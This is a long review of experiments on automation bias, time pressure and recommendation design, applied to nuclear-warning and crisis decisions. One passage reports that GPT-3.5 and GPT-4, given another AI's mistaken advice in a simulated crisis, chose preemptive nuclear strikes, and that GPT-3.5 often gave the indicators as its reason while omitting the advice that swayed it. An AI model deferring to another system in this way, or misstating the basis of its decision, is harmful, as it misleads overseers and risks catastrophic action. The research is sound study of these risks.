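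Rieger and Manzey's 2022 experiments are the usual counterexample to the claim that time pressure increases reliance on automated advice. Their participants screened luggage X-rays in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as finding less reliance under time pressure, but Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasize that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both descriptions could be right, since people can follow less advice overall and still accept a lot of bad advice. The shorter limit reduced accuracy for people without the aid. It also reduced accuracy for people with the aid, but only when the advice came before they inspected the bag.

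One possible explanation for the disagreement is the time it takes to read the advice. If reading takes 1.5 seconds, it uses up a third of a 4.5-second limit but only a sixth of a 9-second one. A hurried screener might sensibly ignore the advice and look at the bag. Time pressure would then reduce reliance when reading time counts toward the limit and increase it when it doesn't.

A face-matching experiment allows a partial test. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. People typically take 5 or 6 seconds without time pressure. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. They had no deadline for reading the verdict.

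As the explanation predicts, people relied on the system more when they had less time, changing their answers on 17.7 percent of trials after a 2-second look and on 14.8 percent after a 10-second look. The system also improved accuracy more after the shorter look, by about 15 percentage points compared with 12. The effect was small, however, and an earlier version of the experiment with easier photographs found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

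Most of the increase in changed answers probably came from people having more mistakes to correct. Hua and colleagues' averages imply that participants' first answers were wrong about 37 percent of the time after 2 seconds and 32 percent after 10. Errors were thus about 15 percent more common after 2 seconds, and changes of answer were about 20 percent more common. Participants were therefore only slightly more likely to give way when the system disagreed with a wrong answer.

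It is unclear whether time pressure made participants accept more of the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44 percent of its initial level after a 2-second look, 45 percent after 5 seconds and 31 percent after 10. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also rejected a lot of good advice. Their final answers were right only 79 percent of the time, although they knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

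Reading time can't be the only factor, because reliance also rose in the pathology experiment described below, where a 10-second countdown ran while the advice was on the screen. A second factor is how hard the advice is to verify. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure was less beneficial when the targets were easy to find. Someone who can spot a tank at a glance does not need to rely on the software, even in a hurry. In the face-matching experiment, participants couldn't check the verdict against the photographs, which were no longer visible. Officers with only satellite data are in a similar position until radar can detect the missile.

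Two other experiments used military planning tasks. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Their main question was whether a more transparent display would help. According to Salatino and colleagues, people caught fewer of the system's mistakes with the shorter limit.

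In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assign cruise missiles to missions. Participants had five minutes, which pilot studies had shown to be comfortable. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to change the plan. The new orders roughly doubled the odds that participants would ask the software for a plan, but the study had only 16 participants and the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42 times). The new orders also added planning work, so the shorter deadline may not have been the only cause.

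Some participants in Boussemart and colleagues' study refused to use a program that they knew might produce a second-rate plan. Others said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best performer under time pressure took the program's plan and improved it by changing two missiles. This is close to what General Cotton hopes staff will do with AI-generated options, although the study's missions had agreed criteria for a good plan, which are often missing when a president chooses between options.

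| Experiment | Task | Shorter and longer limits | Effect of the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey | Luggage screening | 4.5 and 9 seconds | Less reliance, as Rosbach and colleagues describe it |
| Hua and colleagues | Face matching | 2 and 10 seconds to look | Slightly more changes of answer |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Assigning uncrewed vehicles | 12 and 25 seconds | Fewer wrong recommendations caught |
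| Boussemart and colleagues | Missile strike planning | 90 seconds to change a plan, and 5 minutes with no change | More requests for a computer plan |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumor cells | 10 seconds and no limit | More weight on the AI's estimate |

In these experiments, time pressure more often increases reliance on automated advice than reduces it, but the experiments measure different kinds of reliance. These include asking a program for a plan, believing a wrong warning, and changing an answer after receiving advice, which is often the right thing to do.

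Whether it makes sense to rely on an aid also depends on how accurate a person is without it. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave people 5 or 10 seconds per bag and, for half the bags, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time. Anyone who was more accurate than that alone had little reason to defer to the aid. If a shorter time limit pushed the same person's accuracy below 85 percent, it would make sense for them to rely on the aid more.

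### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and her colleagues asked 28 people who worked in pathology, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI program's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

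The AI reduced the participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count commission errors, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold used in deciding whether a sample is suitable for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7 percent), participants followed the program from the right side to the wrong one. In 29, they moved the other way. The AI therefore improved the estimates on average but did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, where an error can change a patient's treatment.

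The countdown did not change the 7 percent rate, with 19 such switches in each condition. It may have made the mistakes bigger, since the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied so much that the 8.4-point difference, which has a standard error of about 6 points, could easily be due to chance.

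The 7 percent figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including those on which the program was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk from each piece of wrong advice was higher. But people who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, will sometimes cross the threshold without any advice, so the program may not have caused every crossing. A control group making both estimates without advice would have shown how often people cross it anyway.

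The evidence on anchoring is stronger. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. Researchers often measure the weight a person gives to advice as

W = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, sees 60 percent from the AI and settles on 40 percent, W is 0.5. Using a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues found that average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The increase was statistically significant. People with more experience relied on the AI less, while people who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

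An average weight near one half is not a bias in itself. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best combination is to split the difference. More generally, the best weight on the advice is

w = h² / (h² + a²)

where h is the typical size of the person's error and a is the typical size of the program's. A countdown makes people less accurate but does nothing to the program, so w should rise. The participants' average error when working alone rose from 13.55 to 15.29 points under the countdown. If the program's typical error was also 13.55, an assumption made here only for illustration, the best weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. That is almost the same as the increase Rosbach and colleagues observed.

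The experts may therefore have responded to the countdown sensibly on average. Their mistake was failing to tell good advice from bad. When the AI's estimate was poor, they gave it less weight but still moved toward it.

Reliance like this is reasonable for someone who makes hundreds of estimates, because the gains and losses average out. A leader who has to decide once whether an attack is real can't choose something halfway between launching and waiting.

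### Decisions without a deadline

Most of the experiments above can't show whether advice makes people decide sooner when nobody is hurrying them, because they fix the time available and then measure accuracy or reliance. A direct test would give advice to a randomly chosen half of the participants, let both groups take as long as they liked, and compare how long they took.

In a crisis, it would make a large difference whether people saw the advice before or after forming their own answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compares the two orders and records response times. It hypothesized that hurried people would over-rely on advice that came first, but not necessarily on advice that came second. Giving the advice second slows people down, because they do the whole task themselves and then have to read the advice and reconsider. Having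 analysts write down their own estimate before they see the software's slows them down for the same reason.

Advice that comes first could save time by letting people stop looking sooner. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment with medical X-rays in which people searched less of the image when they were short of time and had an aid. Searching less would give a leader more time for other questions, but would also leave part of the evidence unexamined.

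People who learn to rely on an aid under time pressure may keep doing so when they have more time. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Those who had been hurried in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it. Complying worked well because the aid was so reliable. The result suggests a risk in crisis drills, since officers who practice only the fastest missile attack might bring the same habit to a slower crisis.

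An aid also does not necessarily free people for other work, such as the deliberation that supporters of AI in crises expect leaders to do with the time software saves. In the flight simulator, the students' second task was to follow a moving target. Those with the aid were not measurably better at it than those without, and they found the work just as difficult.

### How far the results apply to a head of government

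Officers in a warning center resemble the participants in these experiments more closely than a president does. The officers classify signals under time pressure, do so repeatedly in drills, and can compare the software with other instruments. The laboratory results therefore apply best to the first four minutes of Blair's timetable, when warning teams decide how much confidence to report. Experiments in which cadets identify aircraft with AI advice resemble the officers' work even more closely.

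A president would be making the decision for the first time, whereas participants in the laboratory could learn from dozens of cases how an aid tended to fail. In some experiments they also saw the outcome of each choice. Hua and colleagues told participants exactly how accurate their system was, but a president would have no equally well-tested figure.

The president's experience would also be uneven. Experience reduced but did not eliminate the effect of wrong suggestions on radiologists, and their experience was in the task itself, reading mammograms. A president may know a rival leader well but have almost no practice in judging satellite data. Such a president might be willing to reject a forecast of the rival's intentions but much less willing to question a report that missiles are in the air.

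Time pressure depends on how long a person would otherwise take, so the difference between a 10-second deadline and a seven-minute one is less serious than it looks. People who matched faces in 2 seconds had more than a third of their usual time. A president who has seven minutes to consider nuclear retaliation, but would want several hours, has a much smaller share.

Higher stakes might make leaders check the advice more carefully, or make them glad to share responsibility with a machine. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, the participants' sense of responsibility averaged 69 with AI advice and 75 without it, and it was also slightly lower when they had less time. Neither the AI advice nor the time limit had a reported effect on how often they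 attacked. The drop in their sense of responsibility was small, and they knew that nobody would be hurt.

The experiments also depend on tasks that have a correct answer. A missile is either in the air or not, so researchers could score a president's belief in a false warning as a commission error. They could not score the choice between a blockade and an air strike this way, because historians are still not certain what an air strike would have led to.

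Researchers could come closer to a leader's situation by giving each participant only one decision, with no practice and no feedback, but they would need many more participants. An experiment would need about 300 people with a deadline and another 300 without one to show reliably that the deadline raised the rate of commission errors from 7 to 14 percent.

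## Experiments comparing recommendations with other forms of support

Most of the laboratory studies compared people who had a program's answer with people who had none. These studies can't show whether people rely too much on software because it is there or because it tells them what to do. If recommendations cause the overreliance, a government could keep the software and drop the recommendations. Experiments with chess players, trauma doctors and airline pilots have compared recommendations with other kinds of help.

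### Naming the move or flagging the moment

*Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* is a 2025 working paper by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton and at the University of Pennsylvania. They studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official master titles. The participants played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI program showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, they were told only that the moment was critical (an attention signal). In the rest, they had no help. An action signal also tells players that the moment is critical, so the two signals differ only in that the action signal names the move.

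Players who received action signals, which showed them the best move, made that move quickly and played it better. But on later moves without guidance, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals slowed players down and improved the immediate move less than action signals did, but they also improved the moves that followed. Overall, both kinds of signal were better than no help. For expert players, attention signals provided more than 70 percent of the benefit of action signals, while novices gained less from them.

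The researchers think that action signals interrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. One player, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, admitted to having "got lazy" and trusted the signals without calculating. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues suggest another possible cause in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The best move is best only if the player follows it up correctly, which a person may not be able to do. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare players of equal strength, some who found the best move themselves after an attention signal and others who were given it. Both groups would continue from the same position, so any difference in their later play would have to come from whether they found the move or were given it.

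The best design for a decision aid depends on why people do worse on later moves. If they stop thinking, the aid should make them think before it shows them the answer. If they end up in situations they don't understand, it should recommend options they can carry through. A president who accepts a blockade from a list still has to decide what to do when a ship refuses to stop. The loss on later moves is therefore more worrying in a slow crisis, which involves dozens of decisions, than in a missile attack, where one decision may outweigh all the others.

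However, chess programs are almost always right, and a player misled by a mistaken attention signal would lose only some time on the clock. In a crisis, a mistaken alert can lead bomber crews to board their planes even if it recommends nothing.

### Summaries and recommendations in trauma care

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 medical providers, nearly all of them doctors, from six health systems. The participants listened to spoken reports on 12 simulated patients, based on real cases at a children's hospital, and had to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 more seconds to answer.

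For three patients, the participants had no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display also gave a recommendation on each treatment once the report had ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Participants made the right decision about 56 percent of the time without AI and about 65 percent of the time with the summary and recommendations, a statistically significant improvement (odds ratio 1.80, 95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. But adding recommendations did not significantly improve on the summary alone, so the experiment is weak evidence that people need recommendations as well as a summary. The kind of support had no detectable effect on how long participants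 took to decide.

The recommendations probably helped less than the overall result suggests, because they often came too late. In about half of decisions, participants gave a first answer before hearing the physical examination findings. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation (134 of 408), participants had moved on before it appeared. An improvement of 9 percentage points over 408 decisions is about 37 more right answers, but participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation only 15 times. Chance or differences between the cases may explain much of the rest.

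Wrong recommendations did little harm. In 31 cases, a participant had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and the participant switched to the wrong answer in only two of them. That is a commission error rate of about 6 percent by the strict measure, though two errors are too few for a precise figure. When participants had the wrong answer and saw a correct recommendation, they switched in 15 of 66 cases, or 23 percent. Most participants had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have protected them from wrong recommendations but also made them less likely to accept correct ones.

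Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 had ignored them. One emergency doctor found disagreement with the AI useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think", but a surgeon found the disagreement "discomfiting". Several participants worried about the legal consequences of overriding a recommendation, the same uneven blame that officers face over a missile warning.

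Few participants worried about the summaries, and one surgical resident thought they should be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues see a danger in this because a summary can also emphasize the wrong facts, and people may examine it less critically. A government that banned recommendations but let software write the president's briefing would still face that danger.

### Pilots choosing where to land

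In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator decide where to land when they could not reach their destination. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet program. The simplest showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance. The second ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The third gave continuous support, highlighting possible problems at nearby airports starting in normal flight, but never recommended an airport. The fourth gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

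In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg's airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which looked like a good choice but was filling up with other diverted planes. The software did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved over the plain table after an engine failure |
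|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 pilots | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic than the plain table did (p = 0.02). The evidence that continuous support was safer than recommendations is much weaker. Comparing each group directly with the recommendations group, the same one-sided test gives p = 0.30 for continuous support and 0.16 for the combination. With eight pilots in each group, differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

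Half the pilots with continuous support also overlooked the traffic, although nobody had recommended Hanover to them. The program had used red to mark slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways as unimportant, while many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they agreed that the runways were safe. Software can therefore influence a choice without recommending anything, and a red mark on a map of missile bases might influence a general in the same way.

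The Hamburg scenario also comes close to directly testing whether advice speeds up decisions without a deadline, because the pilots were in no rush. The four groups took about the same time to decide (p = 0.66), though with so few pilots the study could have missed a moderate difference. The recommendations changed what many pilots chose, or at least what they failed to consider, but there was no sign that these pilots decided sooner.

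After an engine failure, all three AI versions saved time, although the saving from recommendations alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, the most urgent scenario, recommendations alone were no faster than the plain table, because most pilots just checked the nearest airport. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was not quite significant either (p = 0.073). Many of them had already picked an airport for such an emergency during normal flight, and the recommendation confirmed their choice, while pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it first. One pilot predicted that deciding would probably take "ages" because people want to question the computer and decide for themselves.

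Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was a quick overview of the information, which even the plain table provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the hints, although some disagreed with particular red marks.

The study also suggests a way to test advice on decisions that have no correct answer. Zhang and colleagues planted a relevant fact outside the software's data and recorded whether pilots thought of it, so they did not need to know which airport was best. Researchers could do the same with officials choosing between a blockade and an air strike, for example by giving them software that has no data on an ally's elections.

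### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can rely on it. The tool may ask for the user's own answer before it shows a recommendation, delay the recommendation, or make the user wait before starting the next task. Doctors may take a "diagnostic timeout", a pause to reconsider the diagnosis. Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study proposed seeing recommendations only after they had made their own decisions. One compared this to good cockpit practice, in which the captain doesn't announce a preference first because the first officer is then likely to agree instead of giving an independent opinion.

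According to Mastrianni and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, asking people to decide first or delaying the advice can make them less likely to accept recommendations, right or wrong. This reduces automation bias but may increase algorithm aversion. Users also found such systems less useful. Eye doctors in one study disliked safeguards against bias that added steps to their work, such as justifying certain decisions.

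Time pressure makes the order of judgment and advice more important. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and people moved away from wrong predictions more often when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after people had made a first decision, and extra time made people more willing to switch and accept the advice. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stay with whatever came first. An officer who has to judge first and then has ten seconds to read the software's result may stick with a bad guess.

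In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues found that when people were in a hurry, those who saw the AI's advice first responded faster than those who had to decide first, and were about as accurate. This is the best direct evidence against making people decide first in an emergency. But none of the participants in the three experiments were experts in their tasks, which included choosing medicines and predicting students' grades. A trained radar officer's first judgment should be more accurate than a novice's, and so more worth protecting from the influence of the advice.

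### When the extra time is worth spending

Suppose that thinking first makes people reject right and wrong advice more often by the same amount. Let e be the share of advice that is wrong, F the harm from following wrong advice and R the harm from rejecting right advice. Leaving aside the time it takes, thinking first is worthwhile when

F / R > (1 − e) / e

If a quarter of the advice is wrong, as in the trauma experiment, thinking first helps only if following bad advice is more than three times as harmful as rejecting good advice. If a program is wrong once in 100 cases, following bad advice has to be more than 99 times as harmful. But in the base-rate example, where the event is rare and 91 percent of alarms are false, thinking first would help even if dismissing a real attack were nine times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. The case for protecting independent judgment is therefore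 strong for nuclear warnings and much weaker for well-tested software that does routine work, such as sorting ship tracks.

The extra time can reverse that conclusion when only minutes are available. In the illustrative missile attack with a 30-minute window, giving officers another minute to record their own judgment first would cut the leader's time from 13.5 minutes to 12.5, still more than the 10 available without AI. With a 15-minute window, the officers are already a minute and a half short. They could avoid most of the delay if one officer judged the raw sensor data without seeing the software's verdict while another read it. Only the comparison would then take extra time, but every shift would need another trained officer.

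A president can't form an independent view of satellite data in those minutes. The pilots' experience suggests doing the thinking earlier, for instance by deciding in peacetime how to treat a satellite report of a few missiles that radar has not yet confirmed. Preparation helped the pilots with the heart attack, but in the Hamburg scenario they had mostly prepared for a quick landing, and their plans were of little use. Poulidis and colleagues accept that action signals are better when speed matters more than reflection, and give the example of a warning with instructions for avoiding a mid-air collision. But a president deciding whether to retaliate has neither the single obvious aim nor the well-tested instrument that a pilot has in that situation.

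If advisers met twice a day during a six-day crisis and spent half an hour before each meeting writing down their own estimates, the writing would take only 6 of the 144 hours. They would also be better prepared for the next decision, if the chess results carry over. It would be harder to get tired officials to keep doing something they find tedious, though a government can require it of its analysts more easily than of a president.

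Some designs could protect judgment without using much time. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could show which information is still missing, how long it will take to arrive and how likely it is to change the recommendation. In the base-rate example, a display could show officers that the chance of a real attack is 9 percent, that radar should confirm or contradict the satellite in about six minutes, and that the chance will then rise to 91 percent or fall to 0.1 percent. Officers could read that in a few seconds and would have a reason to wait.

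## Experiments with cadets, the public and simulated nuclear warnings

Luggage screeners and chess players don't face an enemy, so several researchers have tried to get closer to a military decision by asking people to identify aircraft, order simulated drone strikes or respond to a warning of nuclear attack. Some also gave part of the group the same advice from a human instead of a machine, to see whether people defer to machines in particular or to any adviser.

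### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, going by the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they were told whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

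In most test rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. The advice was also randomly right or wrong. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

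Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure probably understates the adviser's influence, because advice that is right half the time will agree with the first answer about half the time. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants switched in 46 percent of disagreements.

Deferring to the advice was often reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing, so they could expect a well-tested adviser to do better. The 23 percent therefore measures how much advice influenced people, and only part of it is automation bias.

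Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They scored each participant from 0 to 1 on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest score, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the highest score.

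The rise is small, and the fall is less certain because no participant scored above 0.86, which makes the 16 percent figure an extrapolation. The model's coefficients give about 19 percent for a score of 0.86, almost the same as for people who scored zero. Very few participants scored near the top, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

There is better evidence that knowledge of AI helped people tell good advice from bad. Among those who had done poorly during practice, people who knew little about AI improved their answer in about half of the relevant changes, compared with nearly 70 percent for people who knew the most. The share of improvements is a better sign of judgment than the number of changes, because someone who changes fewer answers may only be more stubborn.

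### The West Point comparison

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer from what they could see. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent.

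These are shares of all the trials in the analysis. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rate of commission errors was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. By either measure, cadets made commission errors about half as often as civilians.

The 45 percent figure is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 702 civilians had 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45 percent of these, or 1,580, should have come with AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, about as many as all the rounds with AI advice, though the AI should have contradicted the participant in only about half of those. The cadets' numbers show the same pattern. The count of people who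 "rejected" right advice therefore probably includes many whose first answer was already right, so they had no reason to change it. If so, the count greatly exaggerates algorithm aversion.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, though they say they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. About 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit, and those who did may have been more conscientious than most.

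The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 percent right in practice compared with 52 percent. A simple calculation shows why that should matter. Suppose a person is right with probability h and an adviser with probability r, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When the two disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

P = r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

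If the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, this gives a 68 percent chance that it is right when it disagrees with a civilian with h = 0.52, and a 41 percent chance when it disagrees with a cadet with h = 0.77. The civilian should therefore defer to the adviser, while the cadet should overrule it. Kahn and colleagues still find a gap between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but the adjustment may be incomplete because five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

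Knowledge of AI does not clearly explain the gap either. The cadets scored higher on that too, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.25, but within the two groups, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. On Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve, people change their answers most often at a score of about 0.42, which is very close to the cadets' average. The two studies calculated the score a little differently, so this comparison is approximate.

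The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to the adviser's testing history. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (Elsewhere, Kahn and colleagues give overall rates about twice as high, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, without explaining the discrepancy.) It is sensible for an officer to trust a tested system more than an untested one, provided the testing resembled a crisis.

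### What the time limits can show

Neither aircraft study can isolate the effect of time pressure. The researchers made the last five test rounds harder than the first five by shortening the time limit and hiding more of the aircraft. Participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This could be because they had less time, could not see a feature they needed, or were tired by then.

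The time limit also applied to the first identification. Participants do not seem to have had a deadline for deciding whether to accept the advice, so the studies provide little evidence about people who must judge a warning before time runs out. To separate the causes, researchers could show equally obscured aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds in random order, then set a deadline for the final answer in half the rounds.

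### A false warning of nuclear attack

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, describes an experiment that comes closer to the decision Petrov faced. In it, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons, and decide whether to strike first. If they had only read the indicators, they would have had about four seconds for each.

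One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had written or altered it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessments matched all four outcomes for one of the AI groups, while the other group saw one wrong assessment, which gave an unreasonably high risk in a calm situation.

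In the fifth crisis the indicators were fairly reassuring, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike. In the group whose AI had always been right, 31.4 percent launched the strike. The rate was 8.8 percent among people with no AI and 9.1 percent among those who had seen the AI fail.

These percentages represent 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the trusted AI could plausibly have raised the launch rate by anything from about 5 to 41 percentage points. It probably had some effect, but "more than three times as many" is only a rough estimate of its size.

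The AI used only the 25 indicators that the participants also had, whereas Petrov's satellites had detected something he could not see for himself. But few people can weigh 25 indicators properly in 105 seconds, and a program that had assessed four crises correctly might well have assessed the fifth better than the participants could. Across the five crises, participants tended to launch once they thought the chance of an attack was above about 61 percent. Anyone who accepted the AI's estimate of 67 percent was therefore above that threshold even without its recommendation. Because the AI always gave both the estimate and the recommendation in that crisis, the experiment can't show which had more influence.

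Other features of the experiment limit how far the result applies to real officers. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise, and 9 percent had a link to the military. They faced five nuclear crises in a row, so they had less reason than a duty officer to think of an attack as extremely rare. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have reduced the launches. Each participant decided alone at a screen whether to launch, with no colleagues to consult and no radar report to wait for.

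The experiment's main limitation is that no group received the same warning from a human. Tao acknowledges that a credible human analyst might have swayed participants just as much. The experiment shows that a trusted adviser can lead people to override reassuring evidence, but not that this effect depends on the adviser being a machine.

Tao also gave the crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each one ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the indicators as its reason and did not mention the AI's assessment. These models are several generations old, so their launch rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a military that planned to have one model check another would need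 to test whether the first model's advice sways the second. Tao recommends keeping such systems separate so that one does not use another's mistake as evidence.

### Using failures as training

Tao suggests that officers should experience a serious AI failure in training, since a single failure lowered the launch rate to about that of people without AI. This would be easy to arrange, because a simulator could include a false alarm in every course and the officers would not have to learn how the software works.

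The result is promising, but people who saw the failure may have trusted the AI less, with good reason, simply because it had a worse record for them, having been right only three times out of four. In a training course, instructors would stage the failure of a system that might be very reliable in service, and officers who knew this might not change how much they trusted the real system.

The experiment also tested participants only on a final crisis in which the AI was wrong, so the best response was to ignore it. This test could not distinguish participants who had become better at checking the AI from those who had stopped listening to it. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted AI after a failure even when it was normally very reliable. If failure training has that effect on warning officers, they would make fewer commission errors but dismiss more real warnings.

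Researchers could distinguish the two by adding a crisis in which the indicators were mixed and the AI correctly warned of an attack. If the training taught judgment, people who had seen the failure would still heed that warning about as often as people who had not. Researchers should also wait between the training and the test. Tao's participants faced the decisive false alarm within minutes of the earlier failure, but an officer might face a false alarm years after the course, following thousands of uneventful shifts.

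The kind of failure people see in training probably matters too. Tao's AI made the same error in training as in the test: it raised an alarm over a calm situation. That training would not necessarily prepare anyone for a system that fails to raise an alarm during an attack. A course meant to prevent omission errors would need to include that failure.

### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a task with no deadline. Participants saw eight gray images of places for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had shown enemies or allies. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They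 did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right. A reminder at the start described the suffering and death of children that mistakes could cause.

The robot's opinions were random. It introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. Even so, when it disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and in 67.3 percent in an online version with 423. Their accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online, which is worse than chance.

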